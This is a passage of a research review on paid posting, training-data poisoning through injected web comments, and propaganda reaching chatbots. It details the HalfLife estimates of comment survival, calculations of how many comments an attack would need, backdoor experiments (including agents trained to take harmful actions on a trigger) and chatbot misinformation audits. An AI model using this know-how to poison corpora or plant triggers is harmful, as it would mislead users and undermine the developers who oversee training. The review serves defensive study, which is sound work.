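Engagement is the sum of likes, comments and reposts. The average after the change, converted back from logarithms, was about 3 interactions per annotation, compared with a forecast of about 14. The average for the 90 days before the change was only about 5, so much of the shortfall depends on assuming that engagement would have kept rising. Engagement per annotation could also have fallen without any loss of quality, because more annotations were competing for readers' attention.

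Lin and colleagues had no comparable group of users without payments, so the gaps include the effect of anything else that changed on Weibo in May 2025. They also collected only some of the annotations. When Weibo announced the program, it put the volume at about 200 annotations a day, but the researchers found 17 a day in the preceding three months by searching for a hashtag and related markers. If the payments led more people to use the hashtag, annotations grew less than the researchers measured.

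### Whether review before payment makes the difference

The two studies measured quality differently, which weakens the support they seem to give to paying after review. Weibo's annotations held their quality, while Farcaster's rewards mostly failed to improve it. Both studies also measured audience response, with similar results. People produced more, and the average item usually attracted the same amount of interest or less. On Weibo, the quality scores had almost no relationship with engagement (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match). If the same is true on Farcaster, the quality of its paid posts could have risen or fallen without much change in likes and reposts.

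Review could protect quality by removing bad work or by discouraging people from submitting it. Removal cannot explain the Weibo result, because the quality average includes annotations that were not displayed. Discouragement is plausible, since a careless annotation takes effort and may earn nothing. But it works best when contributors can predict what reviewers will accept, and interviews with 15 contributors suggest that many could not. One compared submitting an annotation to buying a lottery ticket. Others described long waits and rejections without clear explanations.

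Weibo's other rules may matter as much as the timing of payment. A limit of three paid annotations a day leaves users little reason to submit more, and paying only for the first approved annotation on a post discourages copies. MOXIE's formula, by contrast, gave credit for each additional post or reply. Corrections also have a clearer purpose than general posts, and reviewers can check them against sources.

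The display figures suggest that much of the extra work earned nothing. About 14% of the study's annotations from before the payments were on display when the researchers checked, compared with 7% of those from afterwards. But Weibo may have displayed some annotations and later removed them, and outsiders cannot see its approval or payment records. Neither study isolated the effect of review. To do that, a platform would have to randomly assign contributors to be paid on submission or on approval, with the same rates and limits, and have people who did not know the payment rule rate the results.

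### From paid posts to training data

Review on a platform does not necessarily protect a training corpus. Lin and colleagues could collect annotations that Weibo was not displaying beside the original posts, because contributors' annotations were also public posts. A developer's crawler might collect them too if it could reach those pages. Posts on Farcaster and Steemit are even easier to obtain. During the Farcaster study, every server in the network held a complete copy of its posts, and the researchers obtained the posts by running two servers.

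Candid.Technology mentioned in passing that X had changed its privacy policy to let AI tools use its users' data by the time it extended access to Radar in late 2024. InfoFi posts could therefore reach the training data of Grok, the chatbot built into X, but the available evidence does not show how many did or how many survived filtering. The Farcaster, Steemit and Weibo studies measure activity on the platforms and do not follow any post into a model's training data.

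Companies may also pay for recommendations on Reddit or review sites in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. This would be harder to study than token rewards because private deals leave no public payment record. Researchers would need another way to tell paid recommendations from sincere ones, and they might not know when a campaign began.

A change in a chatbot's answers would not prove that paid recommendations had entered its training data, because many chatbots search the web while answering. One that starts recommending a bicycle lock after a paid campaign may have found the campaign's forum thread through search. Testing for an effect of training would require switching off web search and comparing the model with an otherwise similar one whose training data excluded the campaign.

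Paid posts on Farcaster would be easier to count. Each post carries an account number, and public records connect many of those accounts to wallets and the wallets to rewards. If an open corpus included Farcaster posts with their account numbers, a researcher could work out what share came from rewarded accounts and whether those accounts earned the rewards before or after posting.

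## How injected comments reach a training corpus and change a model

Studies of paid posting don't track comments beyond the platform, but researchers have simulated what happens next to comments on web pages. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues introduced HalfLife, a way to estimate how often text that an outsider adds to someone else's page would end up in training data. They were studying data poisoning by an operator who automates the posting. Crawlers and filters would treat the comments the same way if a lock manufacturer had paid cyclists to write them, so most of the estimate applies to paid comments too.

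An earlier paper, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), examined two narrower ways to tamper with training data. The first affects image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image from the same address. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets. The second affects Wikipedia, which copies its articles for public download on a predictable schedule. An attacker can time a false edit so that it appears in the copy even if an editor soon reverts it. By the paper's conservative estimate, an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. The researchers also checked two image datasets and found no sign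 that anyone had already exploited expired domains in them.

Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined then adopted hashes, which let users check that a file hasn't changed since the dataset was compiled. Hashes don't protect against injected comments, which are already on the page when the crawler collects it. Comment sections across the web also give attackers more pages to target than Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training corpus for the Olmo 3 models. Other operators publish whole websites, as the pro-Russian Pravda network does, or try to influence a model through user ratings.

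### The chance that a comment survives

HalfLife multiplies three probabilities, each of which assumes that the comment got through the step before:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found a comment system on 3.4% of them. They then took saved copies of such pages, replaced existing comments with their own, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran the text extractor that the Olmo team uses. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Next, they applied the Dolma 3 filters in order. The general rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% overall. Multiplying the 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives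 a final probability of 0.13%, but the paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference.

Because the filters score whole pages, a forty-word comment makes little difference. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, which the researchers did not consider significantly different from 5.5%. Having a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, did not significantly improve survival. The odds therefore depend mostly on where the comment appears. A recommendation in a lively English-language cycling forum probably has a much better chance than the 0.13% average for all crawled pages, the vast majority of which have no comments.

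The 3.4% probably overstates the share of pages where an outsider can post. A page that displays comments may be closed to new ones, require an account, or hold new comments for a moderator. The researchers tested posting only on their own installations of WordPress, the most common comment platform, because posting on real sites could have harmed users. In an appendix, they report that 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. The appendix counts more pages with comments than the main sample has pages in total, so the two counts cannot describe the same set. If the 23% held for the main sample, the chance of inclusion for an operator without accounts would fall to about 0.03%. Paid participants might do better than bots, since a person can register and pass checks that stop automated posting.

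Whether a comment survives also depends on the extraction tool. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common tools on the same pages and applied the same filters to the results. Only 39% of the surviving pages survived with more than one tool. HalfLife used Resiliparse, whereas the public corpus FineWeb uses Trafilatura, which includes comments by default. Deduplication varies too. The first version of the corpus, described in *Dolma* (2024), removed repeated paragraphs as well as repeated documents, which could have caught a comment pasted word for word into many threads. The 0.13% is therefore an estimate for one open pipeline, and commercial pipelines could keep far more or far fewer comments.

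Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on several hundred documents that had passed the filters. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of cases, compared with 1.2% for strings of random characters, which have no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve.

According to the paper, 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia contributes. To reach that level, an operator would have to comment on every crawled page that has a comment section, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on comment injection than to a measurement of what corpora already contain. It also leaves out many of the paid posts described earlier because, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes, Common Crawl excludes pages behind a login and so misses much of social media.

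### Why advertisements drop out

Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts, so it misses programmatic advertisements, even though buying them seems an easier way to place text on thousands of other people's sites at once. In programmatic advertising, software auctions the space while the page loads. The site's server sends only an empty container and a script, and the winning advertisement appears when a visitor's browser runs the script. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 Common Crawl pages. Empty placeholders made up 92.9%, nearly all the others could not be classified, and none contained a text advertisement.

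Some crawlers run scripts, so the team reloaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held an iframe, a separate page embedded in the first, and browsers keep an iframe's contents apart from the host page's text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was either Google's own topic suggestions or stray code, and advertisers had written none of it.

The researchers left out sponsored articles and affiliate links because publishers decide whether to run them, which makes them hard to place in large numbers. But those formats matter for paid content. A sponsored article is part of the page's main text, so there is no technical reason for a text extractor to drop it.

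### What the comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues tested whether surviving comments would affect a model by training models from scratch on web text mixed with short passages that favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They used five model sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The passages made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on ordinary instruction data that contained none of these passages.

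The researchers tested each model on passages it had not seen. For a passage that called Citroën more comfortable than Renault, they compared the probability the model gave the original wording with the probability it gave the same wording with the names swapped. A score of 50% means the model has no overall preference, and 100% means it always prefers the promoted brand. Before fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% when its training data was clean and 71.2% when brand passages made up 0.01% of the tokens, a shift of 18.7 points. After fine-tuning, the shift was 3.3 points.

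| Model size | Shift at 0.001%, before → after tuning | Shift at 0.01%, before → after | Shift at 0.1%, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

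Before fine-tuning, larger models picked up more of the preference from the smallest dose, but they kept less of it afterward. The preference that remains in the two largest models is hard to distinguish from noise because it doesn't grow steadily with the dose, the test used only 20 unseen passages per brand pair, and the tables give no margins of error. All fifteen shifts after fine-tuning are positive, which suggests that some real preference remains. But the three results for each model size share one clean model as their baseline, so they are weaker evidence than fifteen separate experiments would be.

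The passages behind this table were laid out as chatbot conversations, with labels for the user and the assistant, so a developer could easily filter them out. The researchers also tried the highest dose without any labels, the format closest to a real comment. This dose moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points before instruction tuning and by −0.3 points afterwards. On this evidence, instruction tuning removes the measurable effect of ordinary-looking recommendations, at least in a model of this size. The test also measures probabilities, and a small shift in those need not change which car a chatbot recommends.

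Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found a more durable effect in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, an earlier study that introduced the brand test HalfLife uses. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. When brand and factual claims made up 0.1% of the tokens, the models still leaned towards the promoted answers after both instruction tuning and direct preference optimization. The researchers tested lower percentages only for a different attack, which makes a model produce gibberish. The two teams used different fine-tuning data and brand comparisons, so it isn't clear why the preference faded in one study and persisted in the other.

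### What 250 documents can install

HalfLife measures the danger partly against a result in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Souly's team installed a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Their poisoned documents paired the trigger with random text, and the models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

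Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack's success therefore depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data, which is worrying because corpora keep growing. In a second experiment, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success again depended on the number of examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

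None of this shows that 250 documents can change a belief. A made-up trigger occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so the model learns no competing response from other text. Citroën and Renault occur in many documents, and a few hundred recommendations have to compete with all of them. The poisoned documents were also much longer than comments. They averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000, while 250 comments of 50 tokens each contain 12,500.

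Most experiments on false beliefs have needed more material, or a larger share of the relevant text, although they start with a model that has finished pretraining.

- *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents of about 500 tokens each. A false fact typically began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more.
- In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 false facts had a belief rate of 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500.
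- *Layer of Truth* (2025) varied the ratio of false to true text during continued pretraining. Models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases at a ratio of 0.1, and in 27–33% at 0.5.

The last result suggests that a campaign's effect on a model's beliefs about a subject depends partly on how much of the text about that subject comes from the campaign. If so, a manufacturer could more easily change what a model associates with an obscure lock than with a famous car brand. No pretraining experiment has tested this comparison directly.

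More complex backdoors also seem to need more than 250 documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that act as software agents to take a harmful action in response to a trigger. When poisoned data made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the backdoor survived instruction tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. With a trigger that could occur in ordinary requests, the smallest model took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts, and the largest, which had 4 billion parameters, did so on 92.7%. With a rarer trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model did so on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run.

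Larger models thus kept more of this backdoor after post-training, but less of HalfLife's brand preference. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. A brand preference may be easier to erase because instruction tuning changes how a model answers questions in general, including questions about products. That explanation is untested, so an estimate of the risk to a much larger commercial model can't substitute one result for the other.

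### How many comments it would take

To get n comments into the corpus, an operator has to try n/p pages, where p is HalfLife's inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues estimate that 250 documents would take between 100,000 and a million pages. With p at 0.13%, the number is 250/0.0013, or about 190,000. Most of these pages have no comment section, and the operator would post on only 3.4% of them, about 6,500.

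The same method can estimate how many comments the smallest dose in the brand experiment would require, though the paper does not include this calculation. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a 0.001% dose is about 520,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per comment, that is about 10,000 surviving comments, which would take about 8 million attempts.

| Target | Surviving comments | Pages tried | Comments posted |
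|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents of any length | 250 | 190,000 | 6,500 |
| As many tokens as the 250 backdoor documents | 8,400 | 6.5 million | 220,000 |
| 0.001% of 52 billion tokens | 10,400 | 8 million | 270,000 |
| 0.001% of 5.93 trillion tokens, the size of the Olmo 3 mix | 1.2 million | 910 million | 31 million |

These figures assume that every page with a comment section accepts the comment, that the crawler visits afterwards, and that HalfLife's average survival rates hold at any scale. They also assume that each surviving comment enters training exactly once. A developer would include fewer comments by training on a sample of the filtered pages, and would include some comments several times by repeating high-quality pages. An operator who knew which pages were likely to pass the filters would need fewer attempts, and one whom moderators kept blocking would need more.

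The two middle rows are close because Souly's 250 long backdoor documents contain almost as many tokens as the smallest brand dose. But the backdoor documents reliably produced gibberish after a trigger, whereas the brand passages produced a shift of 11.2 points that fell to 2.3 after tuning.

The last row assumes that a model's beliefs depend on a campaign's share of the whole corpus. In that case, a campaign large enough to change the experimental model would be more than a hundred times too small to change Olmo 3. If beliefs depend instead on the number of comments, or on their share of the text about one product, far fewer comments would be enough. Graf and colleagues add that smaller languages are more exposed because a given number of comments makes up a larger share of their available text.

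### Defenses and what they cost

Most filters look for garbled, toxic or badly written text, and a paid recommendation is usually none of these. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned but natural-looking examples into 5,040 clean ones and tried several filters, including a language model that judged quality. Most versions of the filters caught no poisoned examples. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean catching every poisoned example with no false alarms. The test used mathematics exercises for fine-tuning, so the exact rates may not apply to web pages, but a corpus filter faces the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

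Graf and colleagues propose defenses that use the source of a passage instead of its wording. In comment-aware extraction, the developer removes comments before training or filters them separately from the main text. Existing tools already allow some of this. Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* documentation lists a setting that controls whether comment sections count as main content, and Trafilatura users can switch comments off. Finding comments reliably across differently built sites is harder. *AICC* (2025) describes an extractor that uses a small language model to decide which parts of a page to keep. This method takes more computing power than fixed rules, and speed matters at this scale. *DataComp-LM* (2024) chose Resiliparse over Trafilatura because it ran eight times faster and the resulting models performed about equally well.

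Removing comments also removes useful writing. On a forum, almost everything after the opening post is a reply, including the answers that make the page worth reading. A separate filter for comments would keep more of this writing. For instance, it could limit how often the same product recommendation appears across a corpus, although this would also reduce sincere praise for popular products.

With provenance weighting, a developer gives less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. If HalfLife's two counts are comparable, such pages make up less than 1% of the crawl, so little text would be lost, mainly from blogs and small sites with open comment forms. Paid participants with registered accounts would get around this defense, because it is based on how easy it is to post, not on whether anyone paid for the post.

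The third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag comments that have appeared since the last one. A sudden increase in similar recommendations across many sites would be easier to spot than any single comment. But developers would have to store and align several versions of each page, and new comments are normal on any active site. Many pages also have no earlier copy in the archive. Carlini and colleagues suggest a related precaution for sites such as Wikipedia, which is to wait before adding new material to the corpus so that moderators have time to remove bad edits. Waiting makes the corpus less current and doesn't help with unmoderated blogs.

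Website owners can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and checking for repeated messages. Each measure makes commenting harder for honest visitors, and much of the benefit goes to model developers even though site owners bear the burden.

Developers could run the experiment on their own systems to learn how much protection they need. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, in several different amounts, and testing for them after post-training. A developer could do the same with recommendations for an invented brand, adding them to copies of real comment pages before text extraction. This would test the filters together with a model larger than university researchers can afford to train.

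## Whether propaganda sites have changed what chatbots say

The researchers in those experiments planted the text themselves. Outside experiments, the campaign most often accused of changing AI systems is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The accusation depends on five steps: the network publishes an article, a crawler collects it, a developer keeps it in the training data, a model learns from it, and a chatbot repeats its claims to users.

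A chatbot with live search can skip the middle steps of this chain by reading the article while it answers. A company can quickly block a site from its chatbot's search results, but removing something a model has learned is much harder.

### The network and its purpose

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) brought the network wide attention. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reports that the network's sites write nothing original and copy from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administered the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that they published 3.6 million articles a year and thought the true number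 was higher.

Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the network was probably writing for machines, and used the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic of publishing material so that language models become more likely to reproduce a narrative. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, described the same idea to Russian officials in January 2025, saying that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The network has spread some of his stories, but NewsGuard does not describe him as one of the network's operators.

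Low readership has other possible explanations. The operators may mainly want to rank well in search engines, or they may have a funder who rewards volume. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. NewsGuard calls the network well funded but doesn't identify who pays or on what terms. The network's operators clearly coordinate its articles and are probably rewarded for them.

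### One answer in three

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, such as the claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social. It wrote three prompts for each story. One asked neutrally about the claim, one assumed it was true and asked for details, and one was written as if by a user trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false story, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

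Two-thirds of the prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood, and NewsGuard did not publish separate results for the neutral ones. NewsGuard also scored strictly, counting an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. The 33.6% is a reasonable measure of how chatbots handled a mixture of curious, misinformed and hostile users, but not of how often an ordinary user would encounter these stories.

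It also doesn't show that the Pravda network was responsible, because the network copies its stories from other outlets and a chatbot could have picked them up elsewhere. Only 56 answers, or 12.4%, linked to a false story on a Pravda site. Those links are good evidence of influence through search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. That article was far too recent for the model to have learned it in training.

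The first sentence of NewsGuard's article refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning pages they look up, but the article later describes grooming as saturating the training data. Press coverage confused the two further. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the network's articles had "made their way into the bots' training data", which NewsGuard's audit had not tested.

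A later NewsGuard audit offers some evidence about the role of search. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero as they gained access to the live web. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from about 26% to 35%. Some of that rise may come from questions they would previously have declined, which were probably harder.

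### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues ran a more transparent test in April 2025. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's stories, three covered well-known claims that the press had debunked, and five asked about details found only on pro-Kremlin sites, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), four of which used such a link to support the claim.

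The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between 5% and NewsGuard's 33.6%. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", while Alyukov's team asked whether he had banned it. The team also tested fewer chatbots, and by then the companies had been able to react to NewsGuard's publicity for more than six weeks.

The team attributes the Pravda links to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little. A search for the Armenian laboratories finds few pages that deny the story because no serious newspaper has heard of it, so the chatbot relies on whatever pages exist. The results for the three well-known claims support this explanation, since none produced a Pravda link even though the network covers them heavily. The team argues that if the network had broadly shaped the chatbots' answers, links should have appeared for all kinds of questions.

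The effective sample size is closer to 52, the number of combinations of chatbot and question, than to the 416 answers collected, because three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time a question was repeated. All 34 links to Pravda came from five of those combinations, four involving Copilot and one involving Grok-2. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to Pravda, so the data-void explanation for the links doesn't explain most of the false answers.

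Other results fit the account only partly. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* describes research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, in which nearly one in five answers about the war cited Russian state-controlled outlets. Riddle reports that the institute's researchers also blamed information voids, but that questions about NATO and peace talks drew far more pro-Kremlin links than questions about Ukrainian refugees. Newspapers cover NATO and peace talks constantly, so information voids may not explain those links. A chatbot may cite Russian state media on peace talks because Russia is a party to them.

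A deliberate campaign can also fill data voids. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many of them, even if it doesn't target them. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, but they accept that another campaign could.

### Audits of newer chatbots

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) reports a test designed to find this weakness. The researchers chose claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage, and put them to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. These figures include answers that named the source and warned that the claim was unconfirmed. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that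 repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

When the researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from "no evidence" to a flat yes. A single answer from a chatbot therefore doesn't reliably show how it usually behaves.

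At the other extreme, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of chatbot answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the question came from propaganda. The rate was lower still for questions based on ordinary news. Software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and the automated audit collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models, about three per question from each. When the models presented the Kremlin's perspective, their answers cast doubt on it more than half the time. Some cited Pravda sites, but much less often than reliable news sources.

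The results of a third audit, by the British think tank Demos, fall between those of the other two. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organization under EU sanctions. Another 31% used its claims without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them.

| Audit | What the questions covered | Answers | Share repeating or supporting the claims |
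|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, with two-thirds of prompts leading or hostile | 450 | 33.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, in neutral wording | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned organization | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | 70–71%, including attributed claims |
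| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Propaganda narratives and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

The audits used different models and scoring rules, so the table can't show whether chatbots have improved. Much of the variation probably comes from the choice of questions. Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best available guide to ordinary questions about the war, and GDI's shows what can happen when reliable coverage is missing. It isn't known how often real users ask about topics that lack reliable coverage. The companies that hold the chat logs would have to publish that information.

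None of these percentages separates the effect of training from that of search, but two experiments tested search directly. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave models state media articles about territorial disputes. The models' answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media they were given, especially when the articles came from English-language outlets aimed at foreigners. In the other experiment, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Sites on the list had appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, but appeared for only one once Claude had the list. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34), though the sample was too small to reveal a modest effect. Other sites may carry the same claims, because, as NewsGuard had warned, the network only republishes them.

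### What Common Crawl has collected

In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) looked for evidence that propaganda reaches chatbots through their training data. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* reports that the Common Crawl web archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The number of pages on the site grew even faster than the number in the archive. The site makes crawling easy by publishing a sitemap, a file that lists its pages.

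Given these counts, training is unlikely to explain NewsGuard's March 2025 results. A few months before the audit, the public archive held almost nothing from the English site, although the chatbots' developers had their own crawlers and could have collected more.

Forty thousand pages is a small number for a corpus built from billions. Li and colleagues searched FineWeb, a filtered public corpus made from Common Crawl, and found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets, about 200 times as many. Their count includes some articles several times, because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl. Removing duplicates across crawls would roughly halve their dataset as a whole, so the gap would still be very large. Since Pravda copies much of its material from such outlets, a model trained on FineWeb would be exposed to many of the same claims even without Pravda's pages.

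The Russian pages in FineWeb have already passed its filters. No comparable figure exists for Pravda. If its pages passed at the 5.5% to 7.2% rate that Graf and colleagues measured for pages with comments, 2,200 to 2,900 of the 40,000 would remain, though news articles may well pass at a higher rate. Deduplication would then remove some of the remaining pages, since the network republishes the same stories across many sites. Developers can also exclude such material deliberately. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded Russian state propaganda.

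Claims from Pravda sites can also enter a corpus through Wikipedia. DFRLab had earlier found, in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, that Wikipedia contributors used Pravda sites as sources. Blocking Pravda's web addresses alone would not filter out claims repeated in Wikipedia articles.

### What Llama had memorized

DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, had learned any propaganda. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original text. A long word-for-word match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, because a model is very unlikely to guess hundreds of words correctly.

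Meta's model reproduced a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost verbatim. The article promoted the false story that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The model did not reproduce articles from RRN, a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 RRN pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing them, since models mostly memorize text that appears repeatedly in their training data. A model's failure to reproduce a text therefore doesn't prove that the text was absent from its training data, or that the text's claims had no effect.

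DFRLab also examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Most pages on the firms' sites load their text with a script, so Common Crawl captured the pages without it, as it does with programmatic advertisements. The sites also carry, as ordinary text, press releases that advertisers and others pay to distribute. Llama reproduced one of these almost verbatim, a 2023 release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. It also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from commercial announcements.

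This is direct evidence that a large model has learned paid promotional text from the web. It is weaker evidence about Glassbridge, because distribution services send the same release to many sites and the model could have learned it from any of them. A model that reproduces a phone number when prompted with the company's name also may not recommend the company to someone who asks for advice.

### Whether training data is already "compromised"

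DFRLab concludes that LLM training data "has already been compromised", which is true in the limited sense that at least one major model was trained on state propaganda and paid press releases. The evidence doesn't show the same for the Pravda network, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and before Common Crawl had collected more than a handful from the English site. DFRLab acknowledges that testing Llama can't establish how much Pravda material newer models have memorized. It also doesn't report how many articles it tried, so its success rate can't be calculated.

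DFRLab forecasts that the archived pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses", based partly on the 250-document backdoor experiment. That experiment did not test whether so few documents can change a belief. DFRLab also says that only a full retrain can remove harmful content once a model has learned it. This is too strong as a general rule, since ordinary instruction tuning erased most of the planted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

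The best evidence that propaganda can influence models through training concerns Chinese state media, whose staff write for pay under common instructions. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) separately examined several steps by which state media could influence a model. It found that 3.1 million (1.64%) of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus, matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this material 3–10% of the time, at least as often as phrases from general Chinese web text.

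The team then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to Chinese questions about politics were more favorable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where no effect would give about 50%. Nine human raters also compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons.

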